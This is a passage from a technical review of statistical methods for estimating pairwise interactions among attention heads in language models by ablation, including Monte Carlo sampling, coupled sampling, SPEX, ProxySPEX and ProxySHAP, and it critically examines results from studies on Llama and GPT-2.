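For single components, Wang and Jia prove that about $\log(n/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ runs, up to a constant factor, bring all $n$ scores within $\varepsilon$ of their true values with probability $1-\delta$. Their guarantee for plain Monte Carlo requires $n$ times as many. The same argument works for pairs, with the number of pairs in place of $n$, which at most doubles the logarithm. Because the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs, going from one pair to ten thousand adds relatively few runs.

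### The size of the sampling error

Let $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores over all $m$ runs. It includes both real differences between coalitions and measurement noise. Each of the four groups contains about $m/4$ runs, so the variance of its mean is about $4\sigma_v^2/m$. The four means come from different runs, so their variances add up to $16\sigma_v^2/m$, and the standard error of the pair score is

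$$\frac{4\sigma_v}{\sqrt m}.$$

This is usually a slight overestimate, because scores vary a little less within the groups than overall. For a group of $s$ components, there are $2^s$ means with about $m/2^s$ runs each, and the standard error is $2^s\sigma_v/\sqrt m$. Each extra member doubles the error, so keeping the same precision takes four times as many runs.

For example, suppose 10,000 runs have a standard deviation of 0.10 in accuracy, and one pair has these means:

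| State of the pair | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both intact | 0.520 |
| Only $i$ intact | 0.505 |
| Only $j$ intact | 0.507 |
| Neither intact | 0.472 |

The score from 10,000 runs is $0.520-0.505-0.507+0.472=-0.020$, with a standard error of 0.004. This is good evidence of redundancy for a pair chosen in advance. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be 0.013 and the sign would be uncertain. A triple scored from the same 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.008.

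A researcher who searches all 10,296 pairs needs a stricter standard. Even if no pair interacted, about 470 estimates would lie more than two standard errors from zero by chance, and the most extreme would lie almost four standard errors away.

The standard error also depends on how the estimate is computed from the runs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* uses a general form of MSR that multiplies each measured value by a signed weight and averages the results. The variance of this estimate depends on the size of the values as well as their spread, so adding a constant to $v$ can make it noisier. In the example, where mean accuracy is about 0.5, its standard error is 0.020, five times that of the estimate computed from the four group means. Subtracting the overall mean from every value first removes nearly all of the difference.

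### Why the simple form needs independent components

A plain difference between two group means can estimate any weighted Banzhaf value with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so Wang and Jia's claim that this works for no semivalue except the Banzhaf value is slightly too strong. If every component is intact independently with probability $p$, sorting the runs by the state of $i$ and $j$ does not change the distribution of the other components. The four group means then estimate the weighted Banzhaf interaction.

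No semivalue outside this family has the property. For a difference of means to work for component $i$, adding $i$ to a coalition must multiply the coalition's probability by the same factor, whichever other components are intact. This is possible only if the components are independent. Since a semivalue's weights depend only on coalition size, the components must also share the same $p$.

A high $p$ makes the four groups unequal. At $p=0.9$, both members of a pair are ablated in only 1 percent of runs, or 100 out of 10,000. Adding up the four variances gives a standard error of

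$$\frac{\sigma_v}{p(1-p)\sqrt m},$$

which is $4\sigma_v/\sqrt m$ at $p=0.5$, $4.8\sigma_v/\sqrt m$ at $p=0.7$ and $11.1\sigma_v/\sqrt m$ at $p=0.9$. Scores may vary less when most components are intact, which offsets some of the increase.

Shapley's weighting does not allow this simple sorting. An alternative is to sample orders of the components, as *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure* (2024) does for the Shapley interaction of a pair. Any two neighbours in a random order give one measurement for that pair, with everything before them as context. Restoring 144 heads in a random order takes 145 runs, and each of the 143 neighbouring pairs needs one more. Ten thousand runs cover about 35 orders, which gives fewer than 5,000 measurements for 10,296 pairs. The paper also refines its estimator by stratification, which divides the sample among separate classes of cases.

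The other option is general MSR, which can estimate Shapley interactions from a shared set of runs but weights the runs very unevenly. *Proxy-Based Approximation* analyses the case where each coalition size is equally likely. With 144 heads, the coalition containing only $i$ and $j$ then appears about once in 1.5 million runs, but the estimator multiplies its value by 10,440. The paper proves that the variance for a group of $s\ge2$ components is at most of order $n^{s-1}/m$ times the square of the largest value of $v$. The appendix gives a bound for Banzhaf interactions of order $4^s\sqrt n/m$ under the same sampling, and $4^s/m$ if all coalitions are equally likely.

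The paper's formulas also give exact factors. These are the multipliers of $\max|v|^2/m$ in the variance bound for a pair:

| Components | Banzhaf, coalitions equally likely | Banzhaf, sizes equally likely | Shapley, sizes equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 31 | 36 |
| 30 | 16 | 51 | 79 |
| 144 | 16 | 109 | 312 |

The paper concludes that Banzhaf's slower growth becomes an advantage for pairs with more than 256 components, but it compares only the leading terms. The exact factors are lower for Banzhaf with four or more components.

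### What a fixed budget does to the exponential advantage

Equal weights have an exponential advantage under full enumeration because there are $2^n$ runs. With only $m$ runs, divided in proportion to the weights, the measurement noise is $4\sigma/\sqrt m$ under every weighting. Banzhaf's standard error from a random sample, $4\sigma_v/\sqrt m$, is at least as large because it also includes the variation between contexts.

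*Proxy-Based Approximation* proves more generally that sampling coalitions in proportion to an index's weights gives a variance of at most $4^s\max|v|^2/m$ for any index in the family. One uniform sample works for every pair under Banzhaf's weights, but for most indices the sampling probabilities depend on the group being scored, so each pair needs its own sample.

Uniform sampling is also poor at finding long chains. All members of a ten-head chain are intact in only one run out of 1,024 on average. A thousand runs may not include any with the whole chain intact, and the chain's effect can't be estimated from those runs if so.

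### Coupled sampling

For a short list of pairs, running the four coalitions of each pair effect together can be much more efficient than MSR. This coupled sampling, which Aghilar and colleagues call diamond sampling, uses the same context, prompts and replacement activations for all four runs, so errors common to them cancel.

Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the scores with both components intact, only $i$, only $j$ and neither. The variance of $a-b-c+d$ is the sum of the four variances, minus twice

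$$\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)+\operatorname{Cov}(a,c)+\operatorname{Cov}(b,d)+\operatorname{Cov}(c,d)\bigr]-\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(a,d)+\operatorname{Cov}(b,c)\bigr].$$

Coupling reduces the variance exactly when this expression is positive. The first bracket covers runs that differ in one component. Their errors enter the pair effect with opposite signs, so they partly cancel. The second bracket covers runs that differ in both components. Their errors enter with the same sign, so they add up.

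In the four-head network, the backups A and B satisfy the condition. Whenever C and D are both intact, the network succeeds with A alone, B alone or both, so these three scores vary together, and sharing the context reduces the variance to a third. For C and D, only the run with both intact can succeed, so all the covariances are zero and sharing the context doesn't change the variance.

Coupling can also increase the variance. If a change of context raises the scores with both and with neither intact but lowers the two scores with only one intact, the changes reinforce each other. Aghilar and colleagues found that, for the parity function of three inputs, coupled sampling had a higher variance than independent sampling for this reason. They propose checking the condition during the experiment and switching to another estimator if it fails.

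They compared coupled sampling with a baseline that used the same number of runs but drew separate contexts and replacements for each of the four terms:

| Setting | Baseline variance divided by coupled variance |
|---|---|
| Parity of three inputs | 0.86 |
| Synthetic data with a three-way interaction | 3.58 |
| Pairs among ten GPT-2 heads (median of 45) | 886 |

The condition held for all 45 pairs of heads, with ratios from 108 to 9,807. Aghilar and colleagues calculated these ratios from stored scores for all 1,024 coalitions under mean ablation, so the gain comes from sharing contexts rather than from random replacements. The ratios for an image classifier were in the millions, but they came from a single X-ray, and the researchers warn against treating them as a forecast of the speedup.

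These ratios also show when to prefer coupled sampling to MSR. The baseline has about the same variance for one pair as MSR has for every pair at once. Coupled sampling must divide its runs among the pairs, so it is more accurate than MSR when the number of pairs is smaller than the ratio. With a ratio of 886, it would be much more accurate for the 45 pairs among ten heads, but less accurate for the 10,296 pairs among 144 heads.

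Prompts need to be shared only within a context. Drawing new ones for each context keeps the cancellation and also averages over prompts, so the score does not depend on one small set.

### Least-squares fits

MSR treats the other components' effects as noise, but a regression can remove some of this noise by modeling those effects. The researcher draws coalitions uniformly, codes each component as 1 or 0, adds a column for the product of each pair, and fits the scores by least squares. As in the fit to all coalitions, the pair coefficients estimate the Banzhaf interactions.

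In a large sample, the standard error of a pair coefficient is $4\sigma_r/\sqrt m$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the fit's residuals. In the four-head network, single heads and pairs explain 87 percent of the variance, so the standard error for A and B is $0.56/\sqrt m$, compared with $1.5/\sqrt m$ for MSR.

For 144 heads, the fit has 10,441 coefficients, so 10,000 runs are too few to determine it. With 20,000 runs the fit is determined, but there is still about one coefficient for every two runs. As a rule of thumb, a fit with $k$ coefficients and $m$ runs beats MSR only if it explains more than a share $k/m$ of the variance, which is 52 percent for 20,000 runs.

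A common remedy is the LASSO, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. This sets most small coefficients to zero, so the fit works with fewer runs than coefficients, but it also biases the large ones toward zero. The researcher must still list every candidate group, and 144 heads form 487,344 triples.

A fit with Shapley's weights and pair terms gives the Faith-Shap index of Tsai and colleagues, not the Shapley interaction index.

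### SPEX: searching for a few large coefficients

Kang and colleagues avoid listing the groups altogether. They argue that a small number of interactions usually determines a language model's output, so most of its Fourier coefficients are close to zero. Their method, SPEX, finds the large ones through carefully designed runs:

1. Connect each component at random to about half of $b$ shared switches, so that flipping a switch flips every component connected to it. Run all $2^b$ settings of the switches.
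2. Take the Fourier transform of these $2^b$ scores. Each of the resulting numbers is a sum of many of the network's Fourier coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. To identify the set behind a large coefficient, repeat the runs with certain components flipped. The coefficient changes sign if the flipped components include an odd number of the set's members. For the coefficient of C and D, flipping C or D alone reverses the sign, while flipping A or B does not.
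4. Repeat the procedure with other random connections. Subtract each coefficient already found from the new sums, which can leave another large coefficient on its own.

In the third step, SPEX flips groups of components chosen with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from telecommunications. This identifies any set of up to $t$ components in about $t\log n$ repetitions, even if the measurements contain some noise. Flipping components one at a time would take $n$ repetitions.

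The method needs about $C\,2^b\,t\log n$ runs for $C$ sets of connections. Kang and colleagues use $C=3$, $b=8$ and $t=5$, or roughly 28,000 runs for $n=144$ components. The number of runs grows very slowly with $n$, and the method scales to about 1,000 inputs. In experiments that masked parts of a language model's input, it predicted the model's outputs up to 20 percent better than methods that score only single inputs.

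SPEX works only if the Fourier coefficients are sparse, and long chains violate that assumption. A ten-head chain worth 1 has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each with a magnitude of 1/1,024, so SPEX would have little chance of picking them out.

### ProxySPEX: learning from ordinary random runs

Butler and colleagues reduce the number of runs with a second assumption, that large interactions are hierarchical. When a group of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually do too. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80 percent of the subsets formed by removing one input from such a group also had coefficients among the largest.

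Decision trees suit this structure because they build interactions one component at a time. ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Draw coalitions uniformly and record their scores.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree reduces the errors of the earlier ones. Use cross-validation to choose the settings.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks.
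4. Optionally, fit the kept coefficients again to the original runs by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

The trees are a proxy for the network, and they predict its score for any coalition using little compute. ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. With up to $8n\log_2 n$ runs, about 8,300 for 144 components, it also predicted the outputs better than a LASSO without interaction terms.

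The trees can miss interactions that are not hierarchical. In a three-way parity function, the state of any one component does not help predict the score, so splitting on it first does not improve the tree's fit. Butler and colleagues test their predictions on uniformly drawn masks, which is right for the Banzhaf index. Shapley interactions can be calculated from the same coefficients, but they also depend on nearly complete and nearly empty coalitions, which uniform sampling almost never includes in the training data. A good fit on uniform masks is therefore weak evidence that a Shapley score is accurate.

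### ProxySHAP: exact scores from the trees

*Proxy-Based Approximation* introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees but skips the Fourier step. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a condition that specific components are intact and others ablated. ProxySHAP uses a formula to calculate each leaf's contribution to the index, then sums them.

Suppose a leaf predicts the value $c$. For a pair on its path, let $u$ be the number of members that the rule requires to be ablated. If the rule also requires $x$ other components to be intact and $y$ others to be ablated, the leaf adds

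$$\frac{(-1)^u c}{2^{x+y}}\quad\text{(Banzhaf)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{(-1)^u c}{(x+y+1)\binom{x+y}{x}}\quad\text{(Shapley)}.$$

If the path does not include both members of the pair, the contribution is zero.

One tree describes the four-head network exactly. Two of its leaves predict 1. The first requires A, C and D to be intact, and the second requires B, C and D to be intact and A to be ablated. For the pair C and D, the two leaves contribute $1/2+1/4=3/4$ to the Banzhaf score and $1/2+1/6=2/3$ to the Shapley score. Only the second leaf depends on both A and B, so it alone determines that pair's scores, which are $-1/4$ for Banzhaf and $-1/3$ for Shapley.

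The direct method calculates each score in a single pass over the leaves. A tree of depth $d$ can have up to about $4^d$ Fourier coefficients, so the direct method was faster in nearly every test, sometimes by a factor of more than 10,000. It reduces processing time but doesn't reduce the number of ablation runs needed.

### The bias of a wrong proxy

The interactions extracted from the trees are exact for the trees but may differ from those of the network. More random runs shrink the error of MSR toward zero, but they may not do so for a proxy, because a tree model with too few splits cannot represent some interactions however much data it has.

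Proxies built from shallow trees can't distinguish the Banzhaf and Shapley scores of pairs. For games with many players, *Proxy-Based Approximation* recommends settings with 2,000 trees of depth three. Each leaf then depends on at most three components, so no Möbius coefficient of the proxy involves more than three. As a result, every pair has the same Banzhaf and Shapley score in the proxy, even if the two scores differ in the network. For the four-head network, the best such proxy fitted to all coalitions with equal weights gives 3/4 for the pair C and D and −1/4 for the pair A and B. These are the correct Banzhaf scores, but the Shapley scores should be 2/3 and −1/3. Comparing the two weightings therefore requires deeper trees or a correction.

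ProxySHAP's optional correction uses the linearity of the index. If $\hat v$ is the proxy, then

$$I(v)=I(\hat v)+I(v-\hat v).$$

The method calculates the first term exactly and estimates the second with MSR from the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted scores. Suppose the trees reduce the unexplained standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05. With 10,000 uniformly drawn runs, the standard error of the correction, using group means, is then about 0.002 instead of 0.004. (The true error may be larger, because ProxySHAP calculates the residuals on the runs used to fit the trees. In the paper's tests, however, using separate runs for the two steps gave worse results.)

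The correction improves a pair's score when the proxy's error for that pair is larger than the noise the correction adds. If the trees missed an interaction of −0.020, adding an error of 0.002 to recover it is worthwhile. But most pairs in a large network may barely interact. The trees give many of them a score of exactly zero, and the correction replaces these zeros with noise.

### The comparison on 54 datasets

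*Proxy-Based Approximation* tests ProxySHAP on 54 datasets with 12 to 1,776 players, which include table columns, image patches, words and parts of molecules. Where possible, it compares the estimates with exact scores. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude, and for Banzhaf interactions the version with boosted trees had the lowest error in almost every test. For pairwise Shapley interactions, a weighted least-squares regression method called KernelSHAP-IQ was sometimes more accurate when there were about 30 players and many runs.

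Many of the larger datasets favour the method because the model being explained is itself made of boosted trees. The paper notes this and reports that ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks, but none of the players were attention heads or other network components.

The correction's results match the argument about noise. It improved Shapley scores for pairs with up to 90 players when there were enough runs, but it worsened scores for triples when there were more than 30 players. For Banzhaf scores of pairs, it stopped helping at about 35 players, even with 35,000 runs. The paper advises using the correction mainly below 30 players, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the largest group size. On CLIP, with about 60 to 72 players, it did not improve the explanations and took about ten times as long.

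The Banzhaf result is surprising because the variance bound is lower for Banzhaf than for Shapley. The result may occur because the trees already estimate Banzhaf scores well, which leaves less bias to correct.

For a network with 144 heads, these results support searching for promising pairs with an uncorrected proxy or MSR, then measuring those pairs again with coupled runs on new contexts and prompts. At 625 runs per pair, as in the first example, checking the top 20 takes 12,500 runs. Using new data also removes the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest of thousands of noisy scores. It does not reveal pairs that the search missed, but including some randomly chosen pairs in the second stage lets the researcher estimate how often that happens.

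## What has been measured on attention heads

Two studies measure interactions among attention heads over many coalitions. Butler and colleagues sampled 5,000 coalitions of 96 heads at a time in a model from Meta, with every coalition equally likely. Aghilar and colleagues ran every coalition of ten heads in GPT-2 small, then kept only each pair's most extreme effects. Most other experiments measure two heads, or two groups of heads, in a single context.

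### Pruning heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Each experiment treated the 96 heads in three consecutive layers (1–3, 14–16 or 30–32) as players and left the other 928 heads intact. The value function was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice US history questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

The researchers set ablated heads to zero and scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. For example, if half of a layer's heads were left, they doubled the layer's output. One run took about 1.7 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor, so the 5,000 runs for each group took around two and a half hours.

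They fitted ProxySPEX and a LASSO without interaction terms to these runs, then used each fit to choose which 50, 66 or 83 percent of the 96 heads to keep. As a third method, they drew 5,000 random sets of the required size and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the 120 questions. They tested the chosen sets on the remaining 111 questions.

ProxySPEX did best in all nine comparisons. The paper's chart gives these gains, without saying which of the two baselines they refer to:

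| Heads kept | Layers 1–3 | Layers 14–16 | Layers 30–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +11% | +6% | +1% |
| 66% | +2% | +1% | +3% |
| 83% | +4% | +5% | +3% |

The accuracies themselves appear only as plotted values, on an axis from 0.7 to 0.9.

Most of these gains are too small to mean much on their own. Each test question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so a gain of 3 points is about three questions. Even if the two pruned models disagreed on only those three, the result would be as likely by chance as three coin flips all coming up heads. A gain of 11 points is about twelve questions, which is harder to attribute to chance. All nine comparisons also use the same 111 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine separate tests.

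### Energy within and across layers

The Llama study is an equal-weight analysis. Uniform sampling makes every context of a pair equally likely, as in the Banzhaf index, and a pair's Fourier coefficient is a quarter of its Banzhaf interaction. Butler and colleagues report the energy of the fitted coefficients, which is the sum of their squares:

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
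|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Only about a third of the 4,560 pairs are within a layer. If all the interaction energy came from pairs, the average within-layer pair would have 1.4 times the energy of the average across-layer pair in layers 1–3, and 8 times as much in layers 30–32. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot receive each other's output, so interactions between them must arise in later computation on the sum of their outputs.

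Some of the within-layer energy comes from the rescaling. Removing one head amplifies the others in its layer, which creates interactions even between heads whose contributions simply add up. For a layer of 32 such heads, this effect accounts for a calculated 3 to 4 percent of the energy, far less than the 39 percent in the last layers.

Using accuracy as the value function can also produce interactions. The model gets each question either right or wrong, so two heads can interact in accuracy even if their effects on the logits add up exactly. This applies to pairs both within and across layers, so it does not obviously explain why the within-layer share grows with depth. Repeating the analysis with logit differences would show how much of the interaction remains.

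Squaring the coefficients removes their signs, so the energy shares cannot show whether the heads are synergistic or redundant. The shares also describe the fitted trees, so they omit any interaction the trees missed.

The usual objection to half-ablated networks is weaker here because an average run removes only 48 of the model's 1,024 heads, or about 5 percent. Restricting the players to a few layers is therefore another way to stay close to the normal model, although the scores then don't measure how the pair depends on the other 29 layers.

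Using the fit to prune still means extrapolating beyond its training data. Coalitions drawn uniformly from 96 heads contain 48 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Keeping 83 percent of the heads leaves 80, more than six standard deviations above the mean, so the 5,000 runs almost certainly included no coalition close to that size. A researcher who plans to prune that lightly would do better to sample with $p$ near 0.83.

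### Ten heads in GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues studied the task about Mary and John, known as indirect object identification. They chose ten heads whose roles earlier work had established:

- Three Name-Mover heads copy a name into the answer.
- Four S-Inhibition heads steer the Name-Movers away from the repeated name.
- One Duplicate-Token head and one Induction head detect that a name has occurred before.
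- One Previous-Token head attends to the preceding word and supplies the Induction head.

The experiment replaced each ablated head's output with its mean over 30 sentences from a modified version of the task. The value function was the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name, averaged over 30 prompts. Running all 1,024 coalitions for five random selections of prompts took 21 minutes on one CPU.

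For each pair, they then took the largest positive effect in any of the 256 contexts as its synergy, and the size of the largest negative effect as its redundancy. These are the averages over pairs and prompt selections for eight of the twelve combinations of roles:

| Roles | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and Previous-Token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
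| Two Name-Movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-Token and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Name-Mover and S-Inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Induction and Name-Mover | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| Two S-Inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-Token and Induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The pattern mostly fits the known roles. The Induction head passes information about which name is repeated to the S-Inhibition heads, so they work in sequence and show synergy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same sign of interaction for such pairs with everything else intact. The Duplicate-Token and Induction heads both detect repetition, so either can partly replace the other, and they show redundancy.

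These scores are extremes, but they determine the sign of some averages. The Duplicate-Token and Induction heads have a synergy of 0.000, so to three decimals no context gives them a positive effect, and their Banzhaf and Shapley interactions must both lie between −0.226 and 0. The Induction head cannot be redundant with the Previous-Token head under any weighting in the family, and the Duplicate-Token head cannot be redundant with any S-Inhibition head. The choice of weights could matter most for pairs that include a Name-Mover (24 of the 45), because their synergy and redundancy are often similar in size.

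The paper's text does not always match its tables. The text describes pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but in the tables, pairs of Name-Movers and pairs of S-Inhibition heads both have more synergy than redundancy on average. The text also gives a synergy minus redundancy of 0.193 for the strongest pair, an Induction head and an S-Inhibition head, which is below the average of 0.380 for the four pairs of this type. The tabulated values therefore support the prediction that heads in a chain are synergistic, but not that heads with the same role are redundant.

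### Heads that seem unimportant alone

Aghilar and colleagues emphasise three heads that add nothing useful when the other nine are ablated. Name-Mover 10.0 (layer 10, head 0) lowers the logit difference by 0.235 in that context but raises it by 0.783 in its best one. The corresponding changes are −0.052 and 0.534 for Name-Mover 9.9, and −0.020 and 0.441 for the Previous-Token head. The Name-Movers plausibly don't help on their own because, without S-Inhibition heads to guide them, they copy the wrong name about as readily as the right one.

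According to the paper, activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run into another, would miss this. But the comparison is with only one context, in which all nine other heads are ablated. Removing a single head from the normal model would measure the opposite extreme and might well reveal all three.

### What noise does to a maximum

A maximum is more sensitive to noise than an average, because it tends to pick out the context with the most favourable error.

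Suppose a pair has no interaction in any context, and every coalition's value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in each pair effect has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$, and the largest of the 256 effects is $5.7\sigma$ on average. The pair would appear to have a synergy of $5.7\sigma$ and a redundancy of the same size, while its Banzhaf interaction would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only $0.125\sigma$.

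Repeating the experiment and averaging the maxima does not remove this bias, because each maximum tends to come from a context where noise raised the measured value. Aghilar and colleagues prove that if no coalition's value is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, a head's largest and smallest contributions are wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$. For a pair, the limit is $4\varepsilon$, the same as for any weighted average. In practice, though, averaging over contexts usually brings the error far below this limit.

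Independent noise is probably a minor problem in the ten-head experiment. Every coalition in a table uses the same 30 prompts, and mean ablation adds no randomness. If the errors had been independent and large, some of the 256 effects would have had the wrong sign by chance, and redundancies of 0.000 would be very unlikely. The choice of prompts can still shift the effects in many contexts together. Across the five selections, the standard deviation of each average in the table is below 0.1, which leaves considerable uncertainty about an average of 0.2.

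A simple remedy is to find the most extreme context using four of the prompt selections, then measure the effect in that context on the fifth. Errors specific to the final measurement then cannot affect which context is chosen.

A maximum also depends on how many contexts the researcher searches. Aghilar and colleagues extended their analysis to 26 heads, where each pair has about 17 million contexts. For the same six pairs of S-Inhibition heads, average synergy fell from 0.200 to 0.148 and average redundancy rose from 0.039 to 0.158. Every context in the ten-head experiment is also possible with 26 heads, since the 16 added heads can all be intact, so on the same prompts a true maximum could not fall. The drop in synergy suggests that the search missed the best contexts, though different prompts could also have contributed. At the speed of the ten-head experiment, running all 67 million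 coalitions once would take about six months.

The 26-head results also show that a negative effect need not mean that two heads are backups. Pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name-Mover, which tends to push the correct name down, have an average synergy minus redundancy of −0.877, possibly because the S-Inhibition head directs the Negative Name-Mover towards the correct name, and the Negative Name-Mover then suppresses it. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) similarly notes that a negative interaction between input features does not reveal whether they substitute for each other or one switches the other off. Comparing the four runs behind the effect can distinguish these cases, because a backup still helps, or at least does no harm, when the other head is present.

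### Measurements in one context

Measuring a pair only in the normal model takes much less computation. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, did this for heads and MLPs in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each of five versions of the indirect-object task, he searched 336 heads and 28 MLPs for up to six that together carry the answer. Three of the sets contained both a head and an MLP. In each of those three, he zero-ablated the first head and the first MLP, separately and together, and left everything else intact.

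He reports how far the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects, as a fraction of the separate effects' total size:

| Names in the prompt | Relative interaction |
|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.066 |

These numbers are absolute values, so they show that the effects are not additive but not whether the pairs are synergistic or redundant. The three tests also use different pairs of components, so the variation between them could come from the components, the names or both. The tests don't show how the same pairs would behave with other heads ablated.

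*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies the same idea to two groups of heads. It studies how much better a model predicts a random block of text when the block repeats. The five heads that most clearly attend to the earlier copy account for 3.6 to 63.7 percent of this gain, depending on the model. They belong to a larger community of heads that the paper identifies. The paper mean-ablates the five heads alone, the rest of the community alone, and the whole community together.

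In the four models where the five heads matter on their own, the two separate losses add up to much more than the joint loss. The paper describes this as overlap between the parts, but in terms of performance it is synergy between the two groups. The groups can be very large, as in Pythia-2.8B, where the community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads and ablating it removes 97.1 percent of the gain.

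*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* ranks heads by how strongly their outputs point towards one answer rather than another, and sums these scores over sets of heads. It notes that the sum need not equal the effect of intervening on the whole set, because later layers and the final normalisation can respond nonlinearly. It therefore intervenes on all the selected heads in one run to measure their joint effect.

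### Synergy without ablated coalitions

Several recent papers use the words synergy and redundancy for statistical relations between heads' activity. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) records the size of each head's output as the model generates text. It then uses information decomposition, which separates the information about the future that each of two signals provides on its own from the information that only their combination provides.

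*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work in which researchers rank heads from redundant to synergistic and then ablate them. Removing the synergistic heads disproportionately harms performance on complex tasks. This links the ranking to performance but does not give the joint effect of each pair of heads. Two heads can carry the same information without being able to replace each other, for example if later layers use only one head's output.

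*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) comes closer in its mathematics. Bouchaffra calculates Möbius coefficients and approximate Shapley values for heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, a small open model. However, he computes a coalition's value without ablation, as the joint entropy of the positions its heads attend to most, which measures how varied their attention is.

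In the first layer of BERT, almost every pair of heads has a mutual information of about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. Any two heads get this value when each example produces a unique attention pattern in both, even if the heads are unrelated. The result therefore gives no evidence for Bouchaffra's reading that the heads are uniformly redundant.

The scores are of some use in choosing which heads to remove. Removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while random removal raised it to about 38.0. But this tests a ranking of single heads, not the interactions between them.

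### Comparing the weightings on the same heads

None of these studies compares Banzhaf and Shapley interactions on the same network. The ten-head experiment already has everything needed for such a comparison, because a complete table of coalitions determines every index exactly for the prompts used. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Store the logit difference for each prompt and coalition separately. Five selections of 30 prompts give 150 tables of 1,024 values.
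2. Average the tables over prompts and calculate each pair's effect in all 256 contexts.
3. Average these effects by context size to get $d_0$ to $d_8$, and record how much they vary within each size.
4. Calculate the Banzhaf and Shapley scores from these nine averages.
5. Draw 150 prompts at random with replacement, repeat steps 2 to 4, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much each score depends on the choice of prompts.

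Each resample must use the same prompts for all coalitions and both scores. The researcher can then calculate the difference between the scores in each resample, which is more informative than checking whether their separate error ranges overlap. If the conclusions are meant to hold for new sentence templates, resampling whole templates is better than resampling single prompts.

An invented pair shows what the comparison might reveal:

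| Other heads intact | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Mean pair effect | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

The Banzhaf score is 0.038, the Shapley score is −0.033, and the weighted Banzhaf score with $p=0.9$ is −0.21. These heads act as backups when the model is nearly intact and are weakly synergistic once several other heads are missing. If the Banzhaf and Shapley scores kept their opposite signs in nearly all resamples, the disagreement would come from the weights, not the choice of prompts.

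The resamples would also test the noise argument on real heads. With independent errors, the Shapley scores of ten heads should vary about 2.7 times as much as the Banzhaf scores. Errors from shared prompts could make this ratio much smaller, and equal weights would then offer less protection than in theory.

A complete table is impossible for 96 heads, and the existing uniform samples provide almost no information about $d_t$ when $t$ is near either end of its range. The researcher would have to choose some pairs and sample contexts at several sizes, using the same context for all four runs needed to measure each pair effect. Twenty pairs, nine context sizes and 40 contexts per size require 28,800 runs, which would take less than 14 hours on one processor at the speed of the Llama experiment.
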